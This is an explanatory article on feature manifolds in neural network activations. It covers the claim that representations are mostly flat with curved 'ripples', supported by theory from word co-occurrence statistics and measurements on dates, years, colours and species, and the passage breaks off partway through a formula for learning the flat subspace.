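# Feature manifolds in foundation models: mostly flat representations with curved deviations, and what they mean for interpreting scientific models

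## What a feature manifold is and what the flat-plus-curved claim says

A feature manifold is the curve or surface that a neural network's internal activations trace as one property of the input varies. Language models place the months of the year around a closed loop, so that December sits beside January, and they place the years of the twentieth century along a bending line. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, by Goodfire, a company that develops methods for inspecting neural networks, cites dozens of reports of such shapes in models of text, images and DNA. In August 2025, Goodfire proposed that most of a feature manifold generally lies in a flat part, where ordinary distances agree with distances in the world, with smaller curved deviations on top. If that is right, a simple map can recover much of what a model has learned about, for example, how closely species are related, though it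 is harder to determine what the map leaves out.

### Activations, features and directions

A neural network processes its input in layers, and at each layer it computes a list of numbers called the activation. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) examines an OpenAI text model that returns 3,072 numbers for each piece of text. Just as three numbers locate a point in a room, these 3,072 numbers locate a point in a 3,072-dimensional space, so researchers treat activations as points with distances and angles between them. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents in those numbers, such as the month a text mentions, the number of characters since the last line break, or the species a stretch of DNA comes from.

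The linear representation hypothesis is the usual account of how one list of numbers can hold many features at once. It gives each feature its own direction in the space, so an activation is the sum of the directions for the few features present, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. For example, Arabic text about the Eiffel Tower would yield roughly an "Arabic" direction plus an "Eiffel Tower" direction. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) acknowledges that the hypothesis "isn't known to be true", although much of the team's work builds on it.

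Researchers find features mainly with three tools. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) uses all three to study how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts when to break a line in fixed-width text. To do this, the model must track how many characters are already on the current line. The first tool is a probe, a simple model trained to estimate a feature's value from activations. Here the probe was a linear regression on the activations after an early layer, and it predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect.

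That looks like a quantity stored along one straight direction. They also averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and ran principal component analysis (PCA) on the 150 averages. PCA finds the directions along which a set of points varies most and ranks them by how much of the variance each explains. The first six directions explained 95% of it, and within those six dimensions the averages formed a twisting curve. Both results are correct, because a curve can rise steadily along one direction, which is enough for a regression to work, while bending in several others.

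The third tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that learns a large dictionary of directions, each active only occasionally, and rebuilds each activation as a linear combination of a few of them (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025, *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*). Gurnee and colleagues used a close relative of the SAE with a dictionary of 10 million features, ten of which tracked the number of characters in the line. Each of the ten was active over a range of counts, such as about 35 to 55 characters for one and about 45 to 65 for another, and usually two were active at a time.

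### One coordinate, several dimensions

Ten directions for a single quantity sit awkwardly with the idea of one direction per feature. Chris Olah took up the problem in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), where he pointed out that "linear" had been covering two different claims. One is that every feature is one-dimensional. The other is that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense: different features add together, and a stronger presence scales the same vector up. Olah thought the mathematical property was the one that mattered, and it leaves room for a feature that occupies several dimensions. Modell and colleagues write this wider hypothesis as

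$$\Psi(x) = \sum_{f} \rho_f(x)\, v_f(x)$$

Here Ψ(x) is the activation for input x, ρ_f(x) is how strongly feature f is present, and v_f(x) is a unit vector in f's subspace. In the original hypothesis v_f is constant, but in the wider one it varies with the feature's value, and the set of all such vectors v_f is the feature manifold.

Modell and colleagues also define a feature precisely, as a metric space, which is a set of values with a distance between any two of them. Examples include calendar dates, with distance measured in days, and a family tree, with distance measured along its branches. The word "manifold" is slightly loose here, because twelve months or a few thousand species supply only separate points, and the researcher infers the curve or surface through them. Olah suggested a way to check for a real continuum. If a model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday,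 that is some evidence of one.

A manifold's intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it, and its extrinsic dimension is the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains it. A circle has an intrinsic dimension of one, because a single angle θ locates each point, and an extrinsic dimension of two, because its points (cos θ, sin θ) lie in a plane. If the circle is bent out of the plane like the rim of a potato crisp, with coordinates (cos θ, sin θ, 0.2 cos 2θ), one angle still locates every point, but the shape needs three dimensions. Claude 3.5 Haiku's representation of the character count has an intrinsic dimension of one and an extrinsic dimension of about six.

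When points are spread evenly around the bent circle, the two directions in the plane of the paper account for 98% of the variance and the bend accounts for 2%.

### What "flat" means in the claim

The flat-plus-curved claim comes from Goodfire's *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2*, a research update of 27 August 2025 written with collaborators at Stanford. Evo 2 is a large model that the Arc Institute trained on DNA sequences from all domains of life. Based on this study and earlier work on language models, *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2* describes an "emerging picture" in which feature manifolds tend to combine a "dominant flat representation (with respect to the ambient space)" with smaller, more sharply curved deviations, called "ripples".

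In Goodfire's claim, "flat" means that the distances between points already come out right in a linear subspace with few dimensions. The manifold itself can still curve within that subspace, as a ring of months does. The qualifier about ambient space matters because the claim concerns how the manifold sits in the space around it. Mathematicians also call a surface flat when no measurement made within it could reveal any bending. By that standard every curve is flat, because measuring along a wire can't reveal whether it is bent.

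The best way to measure distance between two points on a manifold depends on its shape. For the dates of the year, Goodfire sees a simple circle under a wavy one. On the simple circle, dates three months apart are separated by 90 degrees as seen from the centre, and dates six months apart by 180 degrees. The angle doubles with the time, but the straight-line distance grows only from 1.41 to 2 times the radius. Angular distance therefore matches the calendar better on a circle, while straight-line distance is enough for a map or a timeline. Both can be calculated from the two points alone, whereas a geodesic distance, the length of the shortest path that stays on the manifold, also requires some knowledge of the manifold between them.

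Goodfire explains the idea with a language model's activations for city names. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported in 2023 that a subspace of such activations gives latitude and longitude, so plotting the cities in that subspace produces a recognisable map, which is the flat part. Other information about the cities, such as their languages and cultures, has to go into further directions or into curvature on top of the map. Lisbon and Madrid keep their positions on the map, and the difference between Portuguese and Spanish shows up as a displacement away from its plane.

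The city example is helpful, but it is constructed so that the displacement carries meaning. In other cases the displacement might carry none, and Goodfire leaves that question open.

The claim also requires the flat part to be dominant, meaning that it holds much of the variance, and to get distances right. A subspace could hold most of the variance and still distort every distance in it, or reproduce the distances perfectly while holding very little of the variance. Goodfire sets no threshold for "dominant", but in Evo 2 the flat part held about 70% of the variance of activations averaged by species. The claim is also qualified by "tend to". The researchers generalised from a handful of manifolds that people had already found interesting, and they called their results preliminary.

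### Two readings of the ripples

Goodfire offers two explanations for the curved deviations and does not choose between them. The deviations may encode additional information. In a map of bacterial species, for example, they might encode biological traits of particular groups that the evolutionary tree alone does not capture. Alternatively, they may be predictable "jitter" that helps the model tell neighbouring values apart.

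Jitter is needed because neighbouring points on a smooth curve have almost parallel vectors, which are hard to separate by comparing directions. On a plain circle of 365 dates, for example, 30 December and 31 December are less than one degree apart. Waves in extra dimensions can push neighbours apart while adding little variance. Suppose a circle has eight small waves per turn, each rising a fifth of the radius above the plane. These waves hold 2% of the variance, the same as the gentle bend described earlier, but where they are steepest they nearly double the spacing between neighbouring points.

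The ripples' small share of the variance is therefore a poor reason to dismiss them as noise. If the ripples carry meaning, anyone who keeps only the flat part discards biological information. If they only separate neighbours, discarding them loses nothing about the species, although the model's computation may still depend on them. One manifold could have both kinds of ripple, but in principle they should look different. Ripples that separate neighbours should be regular and follow from the number of values the model represents and the smaller number of dimensions it packs them into, while meaningful ripples should line up with some property that a biologist can name.

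### Where the idea came from

The jitter explanation goes back to informal notes from Anthropic's interpretability team. In May 2023 Olah and Josh Batson considered how a vision model might represent the orientation of a curved line. Orientations form a circle, so two neurons would be enough, one for the sine of the angle and one for the cosine. Earlier work on InceptionV1, an image classifier, had instead found about ten neurons, each responding to its own range of orientations. To see why, Olah and Batson gave a small network a toy problem with many features spaced evenly around a circle. Each feature switched on when a randomly drawn angle fell close to it, and they varied how close it had to be. They called the result "emergent discretization", meaning that a continuous range breaks up into separate units, and described their findings as extremely preliminary.

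In his July 2024 note, Olah observed that neighbouring points on a manifold are nearly parallel vectors, and that a model may have reason to separate them more than the simplest version of the shape would. He suspected that models bend manifolds into extra dimensions to do this. He also warned against seeing a clean picture in the first few principal components and dismissing the rest as noise, since "that noise may be essential to achieving the correct geometry".

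Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied SAEs to the classifier's early layers and found additional curve detectors that filled gaps left by the individual neurons. These detectors give more points around the circle, which makes its shape easier to see. Gurnee and colleagues credit Olah with predicting the ripples and Gorton with observing them in InceptionV1.

Goodfire's post cites this line of work but holds that the clean projection gets the distances right, whereas Olah had warned that it might miss the correct geometry. They can both be right if they mean different distances. Olah had in mind the separation a model needs in order to compute. Goodfire means the separation between things in the world, such as dates or species, which may differ from what the model needs.

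### Why scientific models are a good place to test it

One reason to look inside scientific models, according to Goodfire, is that people can't judge whether a model has understood four thousand letters of DNA by reading them, the way they can with a sentence. Another is that good predictions can rest on shallow methods. In Goodfire's example, protein language models predict which amino acids interact by drawing on memorised local motifs, without fully understanding the folded protein. A third reason is that some scientific models outperform standard bioinformatics methods, which suggests that they have learned regularities biologists have not yet described.

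Science offers distances that people have worked out independently of the model, which language often lacks. Modell and colleagues note that it is hard even to define the right distance between emotions. For bacteria, the Genome Taxonomy Database supplies an evolutionary tree, from which Goodfire took more than 2,400 species. The length of the branches connecting two species is proportional to the number of mutational differences between them in 120 marker genes. Goodfire calls this an "external ruler" for the model's internal geometry. The tree is itself an estimate, but biologists inferred it from genomes without using Evo 2.

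The evidence on the flat-plus-curved claim includes mathematical arguments about how a network should pack a continuous quantity into few dimensions, and measurements in language, genome and single-cell models. Researchers have also intervened on models by pushing activations along a curve or straight across it, and have run controlled tests of whether SAEs recover manifolds of known shape.

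## Theory: why a feature would be mostly flat with smaller curved parts

The ring of months also appears in word embeddings, which are far simpler than large language models. A word embedding gives each word one fixed list of numbers, learned only from how often pairs of words occur near each other. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives both the ring and its ripples from those statistics. This is the most complete explanation of the flat-plus-curved shape, but it yields a dominant flat part only under some conditions. Other explanations start from a shortage of dimensions, from the calculations that later layers perform, or from the structure of an evolutionary tree.

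### Waves from word statistics

Suppose two words i and j occur within the same short window of text with probability P_ij, while their separate probabilities are P_i and P_j. Karkada and colleagues work with the quantity

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_i P_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_i P_j)}$$

which is positive when the two words occur together more often than chance would produce. In 2025, Karkada and three co-authors had shown that word2vec, a widely used embedding method, approximately learns vectors whose inner products reproduce M. (The inner product of two vectors is large when both are long and they point the same way.) The shape that the twelve month vectors form therefore follows from the twelve-by-twelve table of M for the months.

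The main assumption is translation symmetry, which means M depends only on the distance between two values. M should then be the same for January and March as for May and July. Karkada and colleagues found that the months roughly follow this rule in an English Wikipedia corpus of 2.72 billion words, and that M falls off roughly exponentially with the interval between two months.

In a table with this symmetry, each row is the row above it moved along by one place. The eigenvectors of such a table are always sines and cosines, whatever numbers the row contains. The principal components of the month vectors are therefore waves around the year. One sine–cosine pair completes a single cycle per year, the next completes two, and so on. With an exponential fall-off, the variance of the pair with n cycles is proportional to

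$$a_n^2 = \frac{2s}{1 + s^2\pi^2 n^2}$$

where s is the correlation width, in units of half a year. M falls to about 37% of its starting value over an interval of s, before one adds the contributions from the years before and after.

The pair of waves with one cycle per year traces an exact circle, which is the flat part because it lies in a plane. The faster waves add the smaller curved parts. For example, adding the twice-yearly wave bends the circle out of the plane into a shape like the rim of a potato crisp.

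If the dates form a continuum, the formula from Karkada and colleagues determines how the variance divides between the waves, though they don't work out the division themselves. For comparison, the last row of the table replaces the exponential with a bell curve.

| How M falls off with the interval | Circle (n = 1) | n = 2 | n = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, s = 1 (six months) | 59% | 16% | 7% |
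| Exponential, s = 0.2 (about five weeks) | 36% | 19% | 11% |
| Bell curve, standard deviation of three months | 98% | 2% | under 0.1% |

The circle holds most of the variance only when correlations are broad. If months co-occur mainly with their immediate neighbours, the ripples together hold more. The shape of the fall-off also matters. An exponential has a sharp point at zero, which takes many high-frequency waves to build, so the circle's share can't exceed 6/π², or about 61%, however broad the exponential is. A fall-off with a rounded peak doesn't have this limit.

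At s = 1, the waves with two and three cycles together account for only 23% of the variance, but they increase the spacing between neighbouring dates by a factor of about 1.8 compared with the circle alone.

Historical years don't wrap around, so their manifold is an open arc. It still consists of waves, but their frequencies aren't whole numbers, and the slowest wave always turns back slightly before either end of the range. Straight-line distances in the top components are therefore too short near the ends. Karkada and colleagues saw the same effect in embeddings of two-dimensional grids, where the middle was accurate and the edges were distorted. For quantities with end points, distances in the flat part are only approximately right even when the symmetry is perfect.

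Real text breaks the symmetry in places. The curve for historical years in the Wikipedia embeddings has kinks at the two world wars because so many articles discuss them. The vector for "May" sits away from its place on the ring because the word is also a verb. These deviations carry information beyond the date, which is all that the regular waves encode. The theory predicts the relative sizes of the waves better than their absolute sizes, because it assumes that M has no negative eigenvalues, and in Wikipedia about half of them are negative.

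The months form a ring in the right order even without data on how often they appear together. The team tested this by setting every month–month entry of M to the value expected by chance and recomputing 1,000-dimensional embeddings for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The information comes from words such as "ski" and "beach", which co-occur more with some months than with others. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

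Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) extended the result from shifts along a line or ring to other symmetries in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*. If a family of transformations leaves M unchanged, the embedding consists of the basic patterns that belong to that family, just as sines and cosines belong to shifts around a ring. They tested this on the 24 major and minor chords in 371 Bach chorales. They assumed that the statistics stay the same when all chords move up or down together, or when a mirror reflection exchanges major and minor. This assumption accounted for 82% of the variation in M. In the leading plane, the predicted chord positions had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 to the real ones. The chords there form the circle of fifths, a standard arrangement in music theory.

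Their other new case is closer to a modern language model. Aleksandr Berdnikov and Yevgeny Liokumovich had found that language models place 188 stars and constellations on a sphere that matches the sky. Storan and colleagues predicted that this sphere would have ripples in the form of spherical harmonics, the sphere's counterpart of sines and cosines. In Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters, the leading components followed the predicted order, from slower patterns to faster ones. Five of the seven models they examined showed this order. However, the largest component mostly separated stars from constellations, so equating the flat part with the top few components would mix a category label into the map of the sky.

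### Ringing when dimensions run short

Karkada and colleagues take the pattern of similarities from the text, while Gurnee and colleagues start with the pattern a model would need to tell values apart and ask what happens when the model has too few dimensions to reproduce it.

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the vectors for neighbouring character counts are similar. Vectors for counts further apart have negative cosine similarity, and those for counts further apart still have positive similarity again. This pattern is called "ringing", after the ripples that appear in a signal near a sudden change.

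To explain the ringing, the researchers took an ideal case of 150 unit vectors arranged in a circle, each similar to its neighbours and orthogonal to the rest. These vectors fit in 150 dimensions. The researchers then kept only the eigenvectors of the similarity matrix with the five largest eigenvalues, which gives the best five-dimensional approximation in the least-squares sense. The central peak in each vector's similarity to the others became wider, and ringing (alternating rises and dips) appeared on both sides of it.

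The arithmetic is simple when the ideal peak is very narrow. The five eigenvectors are then a constant, a wave with one cycle per turn and a wave with two, all with nearly equal weight. The similarity between two points separated by an angle θ becomes

$$\frac{1 + 2\cos\theta + 2\cos 2\theta}{5}$$

This falls from 1 to zero at 72 degrees, reaches −0.25 at about 104 degrees, and rises to 0.2 at 180 degrees. The ideal pattern is nearly zero at all three angles.

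However, the same example has no dominant flat part, because the once-per-turn circle and the twice-per-turn ripple have equal variance. A shortage of dimensions explains why a manifold bends, but the circle stands out only if the intended similarities are also broad. This agrees with the argument from word statistics, since in both cases the wave sizes come from the same calculation on a table of similarities.

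Gurnee and colleagues also ran a simulation in which attraction and repulsion determined the vectors' positions. They placed 100 points on a six-dimensional hypersphere, so all the vectors had the same length. Each point attracted the six nearest points on either side in the sequence and repelled all the others. The points settled into a rippled closed curve, and the similarities between them showed two rings. In three dimensions, the curve looked like the seam of a baseball. Narrowing the zone of attraction or adding dimensions made the curve bend more. In the limit of many points and a very narrow zone, it would come close to filling the space.

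The researchers chose the forces in this simulation and the ideal pattern in the other exercise, although they based the width of the attraction zone on the error of their probes for the character count. The fit to Claude 3.5 Haiku is good but imperfect. Pure waves explain at most 10% less of the variance in the real character-count curve than the same number of principal components, which explain the most variance possible for that number. The theory also leaves out the model's coarser resolution at higher counts, which means the real curve isn't quite symmetric under shifts.

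The similarity peak also narrowed from layer to layer across the model's first four, and the ringing became stronger. A theory based only on the statistics of the training text does not obviously explain these changes, since the text is the same for every layer. Because of these changes, the flat part's share of the variance may also depend on which layer a researcher examines.

A straight line would avoid ringing, but if 150 counts sit at equal intervals along a ray from the origin, the last vector must be 150 times as long as the first. Language models also rescale their activations between layers, which removes most differences in length and leaves mainly the angles between the vectors. Points along any straight line span at most 180 degrees.

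### What a linear readout can compute

Extra dimensions also let later layers compute more functions of a feature. Much of what one layer passes to the next goes through linear readouts, which are weighted sums of the activation's coordinates. Modell and colleagues point out that a manifold's shape determines which functions of the feature these readouts can produce.

A linear readout can recover a value z between 0 and 1 if z is one of the coordinates, and a gentle arc in two dimensions is enough for that. If the coordinates are instead proportional to 1, z, z² and so on up to z^p, with one more coordinate to keep the vector's length fixed, a linear readout can compute any polynomial in z up to degree p, but the curve then winds through p + 2 dimensions.

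For example, if calendar dates lie on a plain circle, a linear readout can have only one peak and one trough per year. It could identify summer, but responding at the end of every quarter requires a wave with four cycles a year.

Even recovering the date as a number from 1 to 365 requires some ripples, because the number drops from 365 to 1 at New Year and a single smooth wave can't follow that jump. In the formula that Karkada and colleagues derived for this task, a linear readout from the circle alone explains 61% of the variance in the date. Adding the waves with two and three cycles per year raises that to 83%.

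Bending a curve with Fourier waves has the further advantage that a linear map can slide the whole curve along itself, turning the vector for each count into the vector for the next one. Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses such a shift to compare the current line's length with the allowed width. A linear map generally can't shift their simulated curves this way.

This argument assumes that the model benefits from computing these functions with linear readouts, which Modell and colleagues offer as a working hypothesis. It also doesn't determine the size of the ripples. A coordinate proportional to z² can be very small, because a later layer can multiply it by a large weight. That weight would also amplify noise and interference from other features, so the ripples can't be arbitrarily small, but the argument doesn't imply that the flat part holds 70% of the variance rather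 than 30%.

### When lengths along the curve come out right

Modell and colleagues also asked when distances on a manifold match distances in the world. Their Theorem 1 rests on two hypotheses about a feature whose values have a known distance d between them:

- **Continuous correspondence:** each value has its own unit vector, and the vector changes continuously with the value.
- **Local similarity:** for values close together, the cosine similarity of their vectors equals g(d²), where g is the same smooth function everywhere on the manifold and decreases at zero.

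Under these hypotheses, any path through the feature's values, with length L(η), corresponds to a path on the manifold with length

$$L(\gamma) = \sqrt{-2g'(0)}\; L(\eta)$$

Length along the manifold is proportional to the real distance between values. The squared straight-line distance between two unit vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, which is approximately −2g′(0)d² for nearby values. Each small step along the manifold is therefore the real step multiplied by the same constant, and so is the sum of the steps. For a circle of dates with radius 1, the constant is 2π/365 per day.

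The theorem concerns geodesic distances and holds equally for a plain circle and for a circle with regular ripples, which only make the constant larger. It is therefore a reason to trust distances measured along a manifold, which Modell and colleagues found to be close to proportional to calendar distance for dates. But it gives no reason to expect a low-dimensional subspace to hold most of the variance, or straight-line distances within such a subspace to be accurate.

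The local similarity hypothesis also excludes the exponential fall-off that Karkada and colleagues found. With an exponential, similarity between close values drops in proportion to d, not to d², and g is infinitely steep at zero. The ideal curve is then so jagged that its length is infinite. Keeping only a limited number of waves makes the curve smooth, so a model with few dimensions available can satisfy the theorem where an ideal embedding with unlimited dimensions would not.

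### Trees have branches instead of waves

An evolutionary tree has no translation symmetry, because moving every species along by one place always changes some of the distances between them. Karkada and colleagues note that the geometry of hierarchical concepts "currently remains unexplained" by their theory. Still, a simple construction shows what a flat part and its deviations might look like for a tree.

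The tree can be laid out in space by giving each branch its own direction, orthogonal to all the others, and a step in that direction equal to the square root of the branch's length. Each species' position is the sum of the steps from the root to that species. By the Pythagorean theorem, the squared distance between two species then equals the length of the path between them through the tree. Random change would produce roughly this arrangement, because if lineages drift independently in a space with many dimensions, their movements are nearly orthogonal and the squared distance each covers grows in proportion to time. It is an assumption that a trained network's activations behave this way.

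Consider four species in two pairs, A with B and C with D. Each species has a branch of length 1, and an inner branch of length 4 connects the pairs. The path from A to B has length 2, and the path from A to C has length 6. Principal component analysis of the four points gives these coordinates:

| Species | Between the pairs | A against B | C against D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.12 | 0.71 | 0 |
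| B | 1.12 | −0.71 | 0 |
| C | −1.12 | 0 | 0.71 |
| D | −1.12 | 0 | −0.71 |

The first component holds 5/7 (71%) of the variance and reflects the oldest division in the tree, while each split between siblings holds 1/7. This dominance of a single direction is consistent with the flat-plus-curved claim. The deviations from that direction reflect recent branches. They aren't periodic, and they're curved only in the loose sense that they leave the main subspace.

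How much the first component dominates depends on the branch lengths, much as it depends on broad correlations for dates. If the inner branch has length 1 and each species' own branch has length 4, the first component's share falls to 5/13, or 38%. Its share is larger when the old branches are long and the recent ones are short.

In this example, the first component holds most of the variance but puts A and B in the same place, so it loses the distance between siblings. Even with all three components, path lengths on the tree match squared distances in the embedding, so A and C are three times as far apart as A and B on the tree but only 1.7 times as far apart in the embedding. Anyone comparing a model with a tree has to decide whether to use distances or squared distances.

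This small tree does have another kind of symmetry, because swapping siblings or swapping the two pairs leaves every distance unchanged. Storan and colleagues' framework could therefore apply to it. Real evolutionary trees have branches of unequal length and groups of unequal size, so few such swaps would preserve the distances.

### What the theory leaves open

The theory doesn't settle whether ripples carry meaning. Under perfect translation symmetry, every wave depends only on the feature's own value, so the waves can sharpen the model's representation of the date but can't add information about school holidays, for example. But real activations contain more than these waves. Modell and colleagues found clear structure in the components they had discarded to get a good match with the calendar, and they suspect that similarity in meaning is too rich for any simple distance measure to capture.

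A researcher could subtract the predicted waves for dates and study what remains, but this wouldn't work for a tree, because recent branches are irregular and coincide with groups that biologists can name. A deviation that separates one genus from its relatives would look like extra biological knowledge, but it might only be a part of the tree that the main subspace left out. A deviation would count as additional information only if it remained after the researcher had accounted for the whole tree, including its most recent branches.

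It is also uncertain how far these results extend to deep networks, because the proofs apply to word embeddings. Karkada and colleagues found similar shapes in Gemma 2 2B, a language model with two billion parameters, but for US states they left out the largest component because it mainly separated names made of two tokens (the units into which a language model splits text), such as New York, from the others. A language model also adjusts its representations to the context. In the prompt "The month of the year is May", the representation of "May" moves back towards its place on the ring as it passes through the layers. Storan and colleagues say that applying their theorems to such activations rests on "an empirical premise".

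A genome model is even further removed, because the species is a property of a whole DNA sequence that the model must infer. A stretch of genome normally comes from one organism, so two species rarely occur in the same window, and there is no direct counterpart to the table of month co-occurrences. The experiment with the seasonal words suggests that genes and short sequence patterns common in some lineages and rare in others could link related species indirectly, as "ski" links December with January. Neither group has derived what geometry such links would produce in a deep network, or whether it would follow evolutionary distance or something correlated with it, such as the proportion of each letter in the genome.

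## Measurement: how flat and curved parts are detected, shown on dates, years and colours

Engels, Michaud and colleagues found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) that two small language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. They saw the circles in two-dimensional plots of the models' activations. Such plots can't settle whether the representations are mostly flat with curved deviations, because they leave out the other dimensions and don't compare distances between activations with distances on the calendar. Modell and colleagues compared distances for dates, years and colours, and Goodfire later applied their procedure to species. The results depend on researchers' choices, especially which dimensions to keep and how to measure distance.

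### Separating the feature from its context

The activation for "Monday" also reflects the rest of the sentence. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) measured this effect in Llama-3.1-8B, using tens of thousands of short web-page excerpts that each ended in a weekday. Within the plane of the weekday circle, activations for the same day scattered around their average by 0.65 of the circle's radius, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 of the radius apart. The researchers then swapped the final word of each excerpt for each of the other six days and subtracted the average of the seven activations. The scatter fell to 0.23 of the radius and seven clear clusters appeared, because the context had mostly shifted the whole circle.

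A less demanding method is to average the activations for each value over many contexts, as Gurnee and colleagues did for character counts. This cancels out differences between contexts, but it would also hide any real effect of context on the feature.

PCA can isolate a feature if that feature causes most of the variation in the chosen inputs. Modell and colleagues fed an OpenAI text model only phrases such as "1st January" and kept the first few principal components of its output. This leaves some ambiguity, because all the dates in March share the word "March" and would probably cluster even in a model that had learned nothing about calendars. But December also sits next to January, which shared words can't explain.

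Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to search for shapes without choosing a feature in advance. They expected an SAE to cover a circle with many similar dictionary directions, because training penalizes using several directions at once. So they grouped the directions by cosine similarity, rebuilt each activation from one group at a time, and examined the principal components of the result. Two scores measured whether a group's two-dimensional shape could be split into simpler features. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, those for weekdays, months and twentieth-century years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, respectively. The researchers had already picked out these three by eye, and couldn't say why they hadn't found more interpretable shapes.

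The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component was an "intensity" direction, meaning how strongly the feature was active, so Engels and colleagues thought of the whole shape as a cone. Modell and colleagues removed intensity by scaling every vector to length one. When they plotted the scaled vectors for Mistral 7B's weekdays and months in three dimensions, they saw bends that were not visible in two. The scaling also affects any claim that a flat part is dominant, because the circle's share of the total variance is smaller when intensity is included.

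### The geodesic test

Modell and colleagues first plotted the cosine similarity of every pair of values against the squared distance between them, using a distance defined independently of the model. For dates, this was the number of days between them, going the shorter way around the year. If the model's representations reflect this distance, similarity should fall steadily as distance increases from zero. It did so for nearby dates, but it stopped tracking calendar distance for dates further apart.

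Their main test measured distances along the manifold. They linked each point to its K nearest neighbours, using the smallest K that kept the whole graph connected, which was 10 for the years. The geodesic distance between two points is the length of the shortest route through these links. Goodfire measures each link as an angle, the arccosine of the cosine similarity, and adds up the angles. For short links, the angle is nearly the same as the straight-line distance, because the straight line between two unit vectors 10 degrees apart is only 0.1% shorter than the arc.

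The last step is to calculate the correlation between geodesic distances and distances on the ruler. Under the two hypotheses behind Theorem 1, these distances should be proportional.

| Feature | Source of the vectors | Ruler | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | OpenAI text model, first few principal components | Days around the year | Correlation of 0.97 |
| Years 1900–1999 | GPT-2 small, layer 7, isolated with an SAE | Difference in years | Right order, wrong spacing |
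| Years 1900–1999 | The same | Difference in log(2019 − year) | Correlation of 0.99 |
| Colours | OpenAI text model, first few principal components | Angle on the colour wheel | Only weakly consistent |

The colours are the weakest case, even though the researchers had removed pale and bright colours, names of fruits and gemstones, and some other outliers.

For dates and colours, Modell and colleagues had to project the vectors onto a few dimensions before geodesic distances plausibly matched the reference distances. The projection removed most of the manifold's finer waves, so the correlation of 0.97 is evidence about the flat part and the slowest waves, but little evidence about the finer ones.

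### How much a high correlation shows

A correlation as high as 0.97 is no evidence that distances had to be measured along the curve, because even on a perfect circle, straight-line distances have a correlation of 0.98 with distances around the edge. It would help to report the correlation for straight-line distances alongside the geodesic one, and to check the longest distances in the plot, where straight lines most underestimate the distance along the curve.

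The result for years has a similar problem. Ranking the years by their distance along the manifold from 1900 gave almost exactly the right order, with a Spearman rank correlation above 0.99. But recent years were further apart than early ones, so a linear scale did not fit. Modell and colleagues then tried log(2019 − year), because OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019. On this scale, a year in the late 1990s is almost six times as long as a year in the early 1900s. Yet even if the manifold followed the logarithmic scale perfectly, its distances would have a correlation of about 0.93 with the linear scale, for years spread evenly over the century. The bend in the plot is therefore better evidence against the linear scale than the size of any correlation.

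The researchers chose the logarithmic scale after seeing the linear one fail, so the 0.99 measures how well the new scale fits but doesn't test whether a logarithm is the right choice. A square root, or a different reference year, might fit about as well. The finding that the years are in order still holds, because both scales order them the same way. A fairer test would use a model released in, say, 2024 and fix the scale at log(2024 − year) before looking at its activations.

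In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026) choose between candidate shapes more systematically. They specify seven in advance, including a line, a circle, a semicircle, logarithmic versions and a set of equally distant clusters. For each shape, they learn the linear projection that best reproduces the distances between points on that shape, then measure the error on examples they left out. They prefer a shape only if its error is significantly lower than every other shape's over repeated splits of the data.

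Tiblias and colleagues found that a circle fitted calendar dates best in all three of the main models they tested. When the prompt asked who was born in a particular season, clusters fitted the same dates best. The best-fitting shape can therefore depend on how the model is about to use the date. They also found that the errors of competing shapes are often close together, as the 0.93 for years would suggest. Their method doesn't directly test the result for GPT-2, because their logarithmic scales stretch the early end of a range, while log(2019 − year) stretches the late end.

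### A rippled circle

Ripples that push neighbouring points apart also lengthen the path around a manifold. Consider the curve (cos t, sin t, 0.3 cos 3t), which goes once around a circle while rising and falling three times. Over the whole curve, the first two coordinates each have a variance of 0.5, and the third has a variance of 0.3²/2 = 0.045. The ripple therefore holds 0.045/1.045, or about 4%, of the total variance. The length of the curve is

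$$\int_0^{2\pi}\sqrt{1+0.81\sin^2 3t}\;dt \approx 7.41$$

The plain circle is 2π, or about 6.28, long, so the ripple makes the path 18% longer. Variance depends on how far the curve moves away from the plane, while length also depends on how steeply it moves away.

The geodesic test doesn't detect this ripple. Distances along the three-wave curve correlate at more than 0.999 with distances around the plain circle, because changing the unit doesn't affect a correlation. To find the ripple, a researcher has to compare the length of the same path within the flat part and in the full space.

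Noise also lengthens a path. Suppose the 365 dates lie on a plain circle, and each has a random error in one extra dimension with a standard deviation of 1% of the radius. These errors account for only 0.01% of the variance, but they make the path through the dates in calendar order about a quarter longer. Averaging over more prompts would reduce the extra length caused by noise but would not remove a real ripple.

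### Learning the flat part

Instead of hoping that the top principal components contain the flat part, Goodfire learns a linear subspace in which distances match the ruler. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT*, applies the same kind of method to a model of single cells and writes it out in full:

$$z_i = W(x_i - b), \qquad \hat d_{ij} = \beta \arccos\big(\cos(z_i, z_j)\big)$$

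$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i,j}\big(\hat d_{ij} - d_{ij}\big)^2 + \alpha \sum_i \big\lVert W^{+}z_i + b - x_i\big\rVert^2$$

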